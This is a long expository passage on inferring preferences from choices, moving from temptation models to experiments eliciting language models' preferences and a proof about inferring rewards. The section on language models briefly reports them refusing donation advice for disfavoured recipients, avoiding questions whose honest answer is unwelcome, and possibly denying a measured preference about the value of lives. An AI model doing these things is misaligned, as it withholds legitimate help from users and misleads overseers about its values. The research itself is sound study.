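Resisting the story may also have made people less accurate. Of the participants with no access to the story, 52% answered all five questions correctly, compared with 32% of those who were free to read it. People who wanted the story out of reach may have been more careful workers to begin with, so Toussaert controlled for how people had ranked the menus, and the gap was still about 19 percentage points. With so few participants, chance could explain a gap of this size.

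The experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid a choice they would get right, but it gives a much less reliable estimate of how common such people are. Participants decided less than an hour before the temptation arrived, had no other distractions, and knew exactly what reading the story would cost. Mara, by contrast, has to get through a whole morning at work, and she can't easily tell how much one doughnut would harm her health.

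### Other reasons to restrict or keep a menu

The person in the table who resists the doughnut values the three menus at 5, 3 and 2. But those values could also belong to someone who can resist without effort on some days and not at all on others. Suppose she thinks she has a 1 in 3 chance of taking the apple. The full menu is then worth

1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3.

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove that for every ranking of menus that Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows, a model without any cost of self-control gives the same ranking. In their proof, the strength of the temptation varies from one occasion to the next. The person takes whichever option has the higher v + A × u, where A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a lower A means a stronger temptation. The apple then scores 5A and the doughnut 2 + 2A, so the person takes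 the apple only when A is above 2/3, which happens one time in three.

An observer can separate the two explanations by also watching what people take from the full menu. Someone who resists with difficulty should always take the apple, while someone who fears giving in should take the doughnut on two days out of three. Toussaert's experiment allows this check because it gave some people a choice they hadn't wanted. Only one in 27 of them read the story, and more probably would have if fear of reading it had been their reason.

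Even a small fear of giving in could have justified a small payment. On average, people offered close to what Toussaert estimated they would lose by occasionally giving in. But people who thought they might read the story offered no more than those who were sure they wouldn't (13 cents against 15). Curiosity made more difference, with people who were interested in the story offering 20 cents to have it out of reach and the rest offering 7. This fits better with a wish to avoid the strain of resisting than with a fear of giving in, though the evidence comes from only 43 people.

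In *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, Noor (2010) points out that temptation can also affect the choice of menu. If the manager asks Mara what to put out while she can smell fresh doughnuts, she may ask for both because she already wants one. An observer who applied Gul and Pesendorfer's test would conclude that doughnuts don't tempt her, or even that she thinks they are the better choice.

Noor's solution is to ask about menus further in the future. Suppose Mara's considered judgement favours the apple-only menu by 3, but the prospect of an immediate doughnut pulls the other way with a strength of 4, so she asks for the menu with both. If the pull halves with each day of delay, it falls to 2 for tomorrow's menu and 1 for the day after, so for those days she asks for the apple-only menu. Noor defines a person's *normative preference*, their view of what they should choose, as the ranking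 that their choices approach as the delay grows.

This works only if nothing else changes with the delay. If Mara is asked about next year, she might want both snacks available because she doesn't know what she will like by then. Many of Toussaert's participants ranked the freedom to decide first, and some of them may have been tempted as well as uncertain. The desire to avoid temptation and the desire to keep options open can cancel out in a menu choice, just as taste and health can at the counter.

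People who wrongly expect to resist temptation also won't restrict their menus, because they see no need for help. Toussaert cites a study of a large company in which the employees who committed themselves to going to the gym more often tended to be those who already went frequently. The colleague has good evidence that Mara is in conflict if she pays to have the doughnuts removed, but learns much less if she doesn't.

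### One preference with errors, or several preferences

An observer often has a record of what someone took but no menu choices. Suppose Mara's record doesn't fit any single ranking. She may have one preference and make mistakes, or she may have several preferences that apply at different times, such as one for days when she has been to the gym and another for days when she hasn't. Looking only for the best single ranking means treating every choice that doesn't fit it as an error, while adding preferences until every choice is explained means treating each mistake as a new preference.

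Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, suggests a compromise. The observer chooses the number of preferences that minimises

(number of preferences) + λ × (number of unexplained choices).

Here λ sets how much an unexplained choice counts against a new preference. Liang sets it at 1 divided by the number of errors the observer expects, erring slightly on the high side. With 500 choices and an error rate of about 5%, λ is 1/25, and an extra preference is worth adding only if it explains more than 25 choices. The reasoning is that real preferences repeatedly produce the same kind of inconsistency, whereas errors are mostly one-offs.

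Liang applies this to data from Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, who looked for the smallest number of preferences that would explain everybody's purchases. The data cover what 500 Danish households spent on six kinds of milk, with one month's purchases per household:

| Number of preferences | Households left unexplained | Households explained by the last preference added |
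|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Five preferences explain every household, but the fifth accounts for only eight households. With an error rate of 5%, Liang's rule stops at three preferences. At 2% it would keep four, and at 15% only two. The number of preferences therefore depends partly on how often we assume people make mistakes. It helps to check which error rates give the same result. Here, the rule keeps three preferences for any rate between about 4% and 10%.

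In the milk data, the different preferences belong to different households, but the same reasoning can apply to one person in different circumstances. Liang cites a study of financial decisions in which a single attitude to risk could explain the choices that just over 30% of people made across six areas.

Liang also gives an invented example, based on an old story about a restaurant. Diners who see frog legs on the menu take them as a sign of a good chef and order a dish that is difficult to cook. Otherwise they order something simple, and in either case they occasionally make mistakes. With ten main dishes, one ranking explains about 47% of their orders, two explain 93%, and a third adds only 3%. Because the third ranking adds so little, the results suggest that the diners have two real preferences and that the remaining variation is noise.

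### The limits of many selves

We can always explain more choices by adding more preferences. Suppose we explain Mara's choices by giving her three selves, one who likes doughnuts best, one who prefers apples and one who prefers rice cakes. If any of them may be in charge on a given morning, then one of them wanted whatever she takes, and no set of choices among these snacks could count against the theory.

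Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that this problem is quite general. They consider models in which several selves' preferences combine into one decision. Even with a complete theory of how those preferences combine, such a model typically rules nothing out unless the researcher also limits the number of selves.

Limiting the number doesn't always reveal what the selves want. Liang proves that choices alone can never single out a set of three or more rankings, even if the chooser makes no mistakes. They can single out two only if the best option in each ranking is the worst in the other. For example, these two sets of rankings both allow any snack to be taken from any menu:

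| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | doughnut, apple, rice cake | doughnut, apple, rice cake |
| Self 2 | apple, doughnut, rice cake | apple, rice cake, doughnut |
| Self 3 | rice cake, doughnut, apple | rice cake, apple, doughnut |

In the first set, two selves prefer the doughnut to the apple, while in the second only one does. Someone who knew only which choices Mara sometimes makes could not tell which set was hers.

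The most useful extra information is usually about the circumstances of each choice. Liang shows that an observer who has this information can sometimes recover the preferences exactly. Mara's colleague can analyse the two kinds of morning separately by noting whether she has been to the gym. Without that information, the colleague has to rely on the preferences leading to very different behaviour. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of people. An observer who sees only a group's combined choices can identify the hidden types in it only if they behave differently enough. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) is more cautious. For each pair of people, it estimates how likely it is that one utility function could explain both people's choices, without assigning anyone to a type for certain.

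All of this is consistent with Mara being one person. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a single person who dislikes being tempted and whose ranking of menus stays the same from morning to lunchtime. George Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* treats self-control as a kind of bargaining with one's own future choices, which requires neither a separate faculty of will nor parts of the brain with incompatible goals. On that account, a person's incentives are not enough to predict a unique preference, because the choice also depends on what the person expects to do later.

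### Which ranking is Mara's own

Suppose the colleague has all the information the models use. Mara takes the doughnut when it is there, but the day before, she would have asked for apples only. The colleague still can't tell whether she values her health more than the pleasure of a doughnut.

There is a good case for trusting the commitment ranking, because Mara forms it when she isn't hungry and can think about both snacks, and she will give something up to make sure she follows it. Noor compares this to asking a smoker how he would feel about his children smoking. His craving doesn't affect his answer, which may show that he already thinks smoking is a mistake. On this view, Mara would be failing to act on her values when she takes the doughnut, so her choice wouldn't be evidence of what they are.

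However, choosing in advance can obscure what a person values as well as clarify it. On Monday, just after lunch, Mara can easily give up a doughnut she won't miss until Tuesday. Her commitment may also have less to do with health than with guilt, or with what her colleagues say about people who eat doughnuts. When the manager puts out only apples, she may lose something she does care about, such as a few minutes of pleasure in a dull morning.

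A more serious case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck decides that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and sets off to do it. When two men ask who is with him, he lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak. If he could have committed himself to turning Jim in when he set out, he might have done so. Most readers would say that his loyalty to Jim was closer to what he valued than his resolution was, although Huck himself saw the loyalty as the temptation.

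Economic models don't settle this, because the same choices can support different conclusions about what is good for a person. When temptation always wins, Gul and Pesendorfer's model and Strotz's predict the same behaviour. In Strotz's model, Mara's preferences on Monday differ from those on Tuesday, and a change is clearly good for her only if it is good by both. Removing the doughnuts doesn't qualify, because she wants one on Tuesday. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has one lasting preference over menus, so removing the doughnuts is clearly an improvement. The difference is in which preferences count, and watching Mara make more choices at the counter wouldn't resolve it.

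The commitment ranking probably better reflects Mara's considered preference between the two snacks, provided she committed freely and knew what she would be giving up. But that preference doesn't identify a value, since the apple's 5 might come from caring about health, wanting to look thin or liking apples. A desire can also be outweighed at the counter, or in the choice of menu, and still be for something she values. Her choices elsewhere are better evidence of whether she values it. For example, if she values the pleasure of good food, that should show in how she cooks on Sundays.

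The colleague can also check whether her commitment holds up after she has lived with it. The manager could put out only apples for a month and then ask her again when she isn't hungry. If she still wants the doughnuts left out, she wants this knowing what it is like to go without them. If she asks for them back, the colleague should find out why. She may have learned that she had underestimated how much she enjoys them, or she may just want one after looking forward to it for a month.

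## Reading preferences from trained models

Mara's colleague can track one person's snacks in a notebook. A company with millions of customers usually trains a computer model on their choices, and then has to decide how much the model has learned about what they want. Researchers have also begun to give choices to *language models*, the programs behind chatbots, which developers train first to continue text and then to give answers that people approve of. These choices are the model's own output, and whether they reflect any preference is an open question.

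### Models fitted to people's choices

Suppose a canteen trains a model on a year of lunch choices. The model learns that people mostly take the dessert nearest the till, and it predicts their choices well. Its predictions would be equally good whether people liked that dessert, took it out of habit or couldn't see the others. If nobody recorded who chose what, the model can also get total sales right without describing any individual customer.

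Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied online platforms that try to infer what users want from how much they use the platform. In their theory, each user has an impulsive decision process and a considered one, and the platform sees only the resulting behaviour. In a simplified case, an impulse keeps the user watching after each video with probability p, and otherwise the user stops. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) videos, which is two when p is 0.5 and ten when p is 0.9. By making its videos harder to stop watching, the platform could raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 and get five times the viewing without making any video more worthwhile. Even a platform that wanted to please its users could do this, because it could mistake longer sessions for greater enjoyment. In the theory, usage can also rise steadily until users suddenly quit the platform.

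When people use shortcuts to choose, a model trained on their choices can be unreliable on cases unlike those in its training data. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn the decision process itself from choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. Others had counted the features in each patient's favour and picked the patient with more.

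Suppose someone assigns one unit of utility to a patient having any dependants, however many. In most of the recorded choices, one patient has one dependant and the other has none. A standard model that adds up weighted features could fit those choices perfectly by valuing each dependant at one unit. The person would be indifferent between a patient with four dependants and a patient with one, but the model would calculate a difference of three units and, by the logit rule, predict a 95% chance that the person picks the patient with four.

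Cousins and colleagues instead assume that people decide in two steps. They first simplify each feature, perhaps by ignoring it or reducing it to a yes or no, and then combine the simplified features into a choice. The method learns each person's simplifications from that person's own choices, and allows how they treat one feature to depend on another. It predicted choices about kidneys at least as well as earlier kinds of model. But it can't determine why someone simplifies a feature as they do. A person who ignores the number of dependants may think it would be wrong to count them, or may only be saving effort, and would give the same answers in both cases.

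### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Researchers can easily ask a language model thousands of questions about its preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question was a *forced choice*, meaning the model could answer only "A" or "B" when asked which state of the world it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

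They then fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model in which each outcome has its own average utility, μ, and its own amount of noise, σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Suppose x has an average of 1 and the other option has an average of 0.2, with noise whose standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.6. The square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations is then 1, and the language model should pick x 79% of the time.

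Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes, and utilities fitted to some of the answers predicted the rest more accurately. The values that larger models placed on gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these emerge as the models grow.

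Some of the apparent values were alarming. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people in each one:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, then one life in that country has the same utility as about ten lives (e^2.3) in the other. The researchers found roughly this ratio between Japan and the United States for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

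These outcomes were hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences. The choice is also a very small piece of behaviour. A language model gives a numerical score to every word or part of a word that could come next, and the scores determine how likely each one is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that when the answer is a single letter, the gap between the scores for the permitted letters completely determines the model's ranking. A gap of 1 in favour of "A" gives "A" a 73% chance, as in Mara's case. An observer can therefore measure the immediate source of a model's choice more directly than anyone could measure Mara's. Finding out whether the same ranking affects anything the model does besides printing letters requires a separate test.

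### Making an outcome better

A utility function that describes real preferences should also hold when the options change slightly. For example, if Mara prefers a doughnut to an apple, and a fresh doughnut to an ordinary one, she should prefer the fresh doughnut to the apple. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested language models this way, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list.

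The researchers turned each outcome into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions. People then checked them and had 35 ladders revised, and another language model, GPT-5.5, tested whether the order was clear. That left 100 ladders. The researchers asked each model to choose between versions on the same ladder, and then between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.

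When two versions of the same outcome were side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Against an unrelated outcome, a model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often with every step up. Only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons met that condition at all six steps:

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
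| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | |

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips at different steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way, because 0.92⁶ is about 0.6. The average includes a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Without it, the average is 62.8%. In most comparisons, the models chose an outcome more often as it got better, and a curve that never fell fitted their choices closely.

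Even so, the dips are probably not just noise. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, and the models usually favoured one option heavily. The models also clearly recognised the better version when they saw both together. The result suggests that they judged each comparison somewhat afresh, without using a fixed scale of value. This is compatible with the very low rate of circles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list of 500 are usually far apart in value, so even a rough sense of better and worse will put them in a consistent order. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer together.

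Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that larger models are more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, whether or not the models reasoned first. Reasoning first made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less so. The researchers also report large differences between subjects. Models answered most consistently about life and species and least consistently about personal freedom. But only four of the 100 ladders were about life and species, and three about personal freedom, so those averages could easily change with a few more ladders.

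### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will appear to rank the options even if it has no preference, as would a person who answered by tossing a coin. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) therefore also allowed the answers "equal" and "depends" when they tested 24 language models, from families including Llama, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

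The researchers compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. For the revealed ranking, they described 3,000 dilemmas, asked what the model would do, and credited the values its answer favoured. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so "revealed" has a weaker meaning here than in Mara's case. When models had to choose one option in every question, how closely the two rankings matched varied widely between models.

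When the researchers allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the questions about stated values, those values usually matched the model's behaviour more closely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Leaving out weak opinions would have this effect. Suppose a model has firm views on half of the pairs, which it always acts on, and answers the rest at random. Its forced answers will match its behaviour 75% of the time, but if it can say "equal" when it has no firm view, its remaining answers will always match.

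When the researchers allowed the extra answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. The Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. The researchers dropped neutral answers before calculating the rankings, which left very little to rank for some models, so the drop doesn't show that stated values have no connection with behaviour.

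One possible explanation for the neutral answers is that the models had no settled priorities in those situations. Another is that they learned in training that "it depends" is a safe reply to a moral question. Either way, an observer who sees only forced choices can't tell a firm priority from an answer the model would have avoided if it could. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely brought the ranking implied by its choices closer to the stated one, and often pushed the two further apart.

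### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If Mara wants a doughnut, she will usually do something to get one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the outcomes that language models choose also motivate them to act. It tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

The experiment had three stages:

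1. The researchers used forced choices to work out each model's ranking of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of pandas or of people from a particular country. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for checking.
2. They asked the model to write something for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.
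3. A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome had been on offer.

If the preferred outcomes worked as incentives, writing done for them should have won clearly more than half the time. The researchers also changed other parts of the instructions, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. Leaving out ties, the results were:

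| Comparison | How often the first kind of writing won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure for preferred outcomes was no better than chance, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points across 8,400 comparisons. None of the seven models did reliably better on any of the four tasks. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. An appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had not been doing their best.

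A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's informal account of the experiment, objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake and so wouldn't work harder for a prize they didn't believe in. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes had appeared in the same kind of prompt and had made the writing worse. The models' written reasoning also showed many more signs of taking the scenario at face value than of suspicion.

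The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Developers train models to avoid helping with things like biological weapons, so a model could react to the mention of one whether or not it believed the sponsor was real. Saving pandas and similar outcomes don't trigger a trained reaction of that kind, so they might have an effect only if the model took the offer seriously. The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the topic of the essay, which a well-trained assistant might take as an instruction to ignore the prize. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people, and plenty of people who care about pandas might write much the same essay about bicycle lanes with or without a promise to save 60 pandas.

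Still, the experiment removes one reason to worry about the forced choices. The models' rankings included preferences that probably nobody intended, such as valuing people from some countries far above others, but those rankings had no detectable effect on how well the models worked in this experiment. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences may guide behaviour in situations they didn't test.

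### Where preferences and behaviour agree

Other researchers have found behaviour that does match models' stated preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five unnamed leading models from two companies. They had each model rank 72 possible donation recipients, then looked at what it did in separate conversations.

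When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, all five models nearly always recommended the one they had ranked higher (rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98). This isn't very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions, and the same habit of answering could produce both results.

The refusals are more interesting because no question had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Models often declined to give advice about donations, and the researchers counted how many times they had to repeat a request to get an answer. All five models refused more often for recipients they had ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But here too, the rankings and refusals could have a common cause. If some recipients are controversial, training could have taught a model both to rank them low and to avoid discussing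 them.

Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they liked, one tended the other way, and two showed no clear pattern. The differences were tiny. One of the first two models got 88.9% right for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. On longer tasks that involved searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems, the researchers found no effect, although they had too little data to detect a small one. These results fit well with Zhou and Ackerman's. Preferences predicted what the models recommended and refused, but had little or no influence on how well they worked.

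Preferences between tasks may be different, because the model then does the task it chose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they offered each model two tasks and had it carry out the one it picked. Models tended to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Models also did better work on tasks they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between their ratings and another model's assessment of the results.

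Ackerman suggests another explanation for those correlations, which is that a model's rating of its motivation may really be a forecast of how well it will do, since models rated coding tasks highly and gave low ratings to tasks like counting to a billion. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. Nahum and colleagues changed how a task was framed. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably made its work worse, whereas promising a reward or threatening a punishment had mixed effects. But one of the discouraging messages also told the model there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try hard.

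### Making the models do what they choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments on choosing between tasks, and one of the most recent. It offered pairs of tasks to 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required each model to start on the task it chose.

In one test, models chose whether to do a task a certain number of times or twice that many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the smaller number more often for the tedious tasks, and the difference was larger in more capable models. A preference for short answers alone would not explain this, because the difference remained when the researchers compared tasks that needed answers of the same length. Wang and colleagues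 call the pattern tedium aversion, and they see no obvious reason why a company would train a model to have it.

A simpler explanation may be that the model is avoiding mistakes. Sorting a list has right and wrong answers, and a longer list gives more chances to make a mistake, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model whose training had rewarded correct answers might choose the shorter list for that reason. The researchers could check this by offering tedious tasks that are impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word over and over.

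In another test, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. For the rest, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then wrote questions that would produce similar answers. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question without that problem.

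Wang and colleagues call these revealed preferences because each choice has a consequence. In experiments with people, the consequence is usually money, which the participants already want. Here the model has to do the task it chose, which matters to it only if it cares what it does, and the experiment was supposed to find out whether it cares. The design shows that the answer "A" leads to the corresponding behaviour, but it can't show that the model would mind if someone switched the tasks afterwards.

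Six of the 20 models were also strongly biased towards one position. When the two questions were otherwise evenly matched, these models chose the one in the favoured position at least 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from their rankings. They left it in when measuring how often choices went in circles, because they considered such choices incoherent whatever the cause. More capable models made circular choices less often, but for one of the two sets of tasks this trend became too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers excluded the most biased models.

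Anthropic reports tests of this kind on its own models. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on which tasks the model prefers and another on how it trades improvements in its own welfare against values it learned in training. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) covers similar topics and describes that model as the most consistent the company had tested in its model welfare evaluations. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's reports cover only five features of a task: how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves.

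Anthropic trains its models towards a written set of values called a constitution. A model's preference for helpful and harmless tasks is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the model has developed goals of its own. Preferences that nobody trained for, such as the dislike of tedious work, would be better evidence of such goals if simpler explanations couldn't account for them.

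### A learned answer, a role or a preference

Much of the evidence from forced choices could come from a *learned answer pattern*. People's writing nearly always treats saving a life as better than receiving a kayak, so a program trained to continue text will tend to answer the same way. The base model in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, which had no training as an assistant, supports this explanation. Its choices followed the order of the ladder in most comparisons, though much less consistently than the other models' choices did. A learned pattern would also explain why rankings can predict further answers very well but have no effect on essay quality. Slama and colleagues think their own results probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than the deliberate pursuit of a goal.

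Another possibility is that the model is playing a role. A language model has learned from the writing of many kinds of people, and developers train it to answer as one particular character, usually a helpful assistant. An actor playing a miser will hesitate over every bill, and an audience could infer a consistent set of preferences from this, but they would be the character's. Findings differ on how much this matters for language models. Wang and colleagues cite several papers in which a model's behaviour largely follows the character it is playing. Slama and colleagues cite one by Bruce Lee and others in which models' values stayed much the same when the researchers asked them to play different characters. Dislike of tedious work doesn't fit the part of a helpful assistant very well, as Wang and colleagues point out, although it would fit a tired human assistant.

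The remaining explanation is a *preference that guides action*, a lasting state of the model that affects what it does in many different situations. The best evidence for this comes from the refusals and the choices of task, because they give evidence of the preference beyond the model's answers to questions about its preferences.

These explanations don't completely exclude each other. On Dietrich and List's functionalist view, what counts is the role a preference plays in producing choices, however it arose. Mara may have learned to like doughnuts from her parents, and she may act as the cheerful colleague at work, but she still has preferences. Similarly, a model that has learned to avoid harmful requests in many settings has something that works like a preference, even if it began as a pattern in the training data. What matters is how widely the pattern affects the model's behavior. The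 ranking of lives by country has so far predicted other forced choices, but Zhou and Ackerman looked for its effects elsewhere and didn't find them. The aversion to some donation recipients appears in rankings, advice and refusals, but hardly affects the quality of a model's work.

Observers can learn more by comparing what a model does in very different situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares the preferences a model shows in strategic games with those it shows in fifteen kinds of choice test, many borrowed from experiments with people. The statistical model allows for errors by combining the logit rule with occasional lapses, in which the language model answers at random. This helps separate a change in preferences from a change in how noisy the answers are.

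Researchers could also combine the two experiments that come closest to testing for desire. Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes in the outside world, which the models would never see. Wang and colleagues found tasks that models repeatedly choose, but didn't use them as rewards. A researcher could tell a model that if it sorts a list of words correctly, it may write metaphors next, and otherwise it will have to sort another list. The researcher could then keep the promise, so the model would have no reason to treat the offer as fake. If models that usually choose metaphors sorted more accurately under this arrangement, and did so in several roles, a learned answer to a question about preferences would no longer be enough to explain their choices.

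## Deciding what must be assumed

Each test so far uses more observations to rule out some explanation of a choice. Suppose Mara's colleague had every possible observation, and so knew what Mara would take from any menu on any morning, however hungry or rushed she was, and what she would say if asked about it. The colleague could predict everything Mara did, but could not work out what Mara wants without assuming something about how her wants lead to her actions.

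Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a paper on computer programs that try to learn what people want by watching them. The proof applies equally to a human observer.

### Three Maras who act alike

The proof divides behaviour into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives every possible action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, is the process, rational or not, that turns those wants into behaviour. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, then

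p(R) = π.

The colleague knows π and has to find p and R. At least three very different pairs fit:

| | Reward for doughnut | Reward for apple | Planner | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Mara | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Doughnut |
| Contrary Mara | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Doughnut |
| Rule-following Mara | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "take the doughnut" | Doughnut |

They would act alike on every other menu too. If willing Mara likes cake even more than doughnuts, contrary Mara hates it even more, and rule-following Mara has a rule about cake.

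Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any behaviour π, every reward function is compatible with π under some planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. With such a planner, Mara could want doughnuts, a quiet life or a world without apples, and she would still do exactly what she does.

The two unknowns here are what Mara wants and how well she pursues it, whereas in the similar problem with the tickets for wet and dry weather, they were her beliefs and her desires. If the colleague could assume that she always did what was best by her own standards, watching her in enough different settings would reveal nearly everything about her wants, but without that assumption, watching her more doesn't help.

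The gap matters when somebody acts on her behalf. Suppose the office manager orders Mara's snack for 20 mornings, and each wrong snack counts as a loss of 1. If the manager orders doughnuts on d mornings, the loss is 20 − d for willing Mara and d for contrary Mara. The two losses add up to 20, so one of them is at least 10 whatever the manager does. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, more generally, someone who knows nothing about the reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

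### Why simpler explanations don't help

Most people would dismiss contrary Mara as far-fetched. They could justify this with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a full description of something, here a planner and a reward function. By this measure, willing Mara has no advantage over contrary Mara.

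Reversing an explanation costs almost nothing. Take any planner and reward function that fit Mara's behaviour, put a minus sign in front of every reward, and have the planner flip the signs back before it does anything else. If −p is the planner that does this, then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The program grows by a few symbols at most, however long it was originally. It may not grow at all, since a program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest.

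Other explanations are simpler than any realistic one. A planner and reward function that fit Mara's behaviour are enough to reproduce it, so describing the two can't take much less space than describing the behaviour on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that add almost nothing to that minimum, which they call degenerate:

- Mara wants nothing, and her planner is simply a description of what she does.
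- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the highest reward.
- In every situation she wants to do anything else, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

A realistic explanation also has to imply, for example, that Monday's doughnut was a lapse and Tuesday's was not, and a record of what Mara does on Mondays and Tuesdays doesn't include that.

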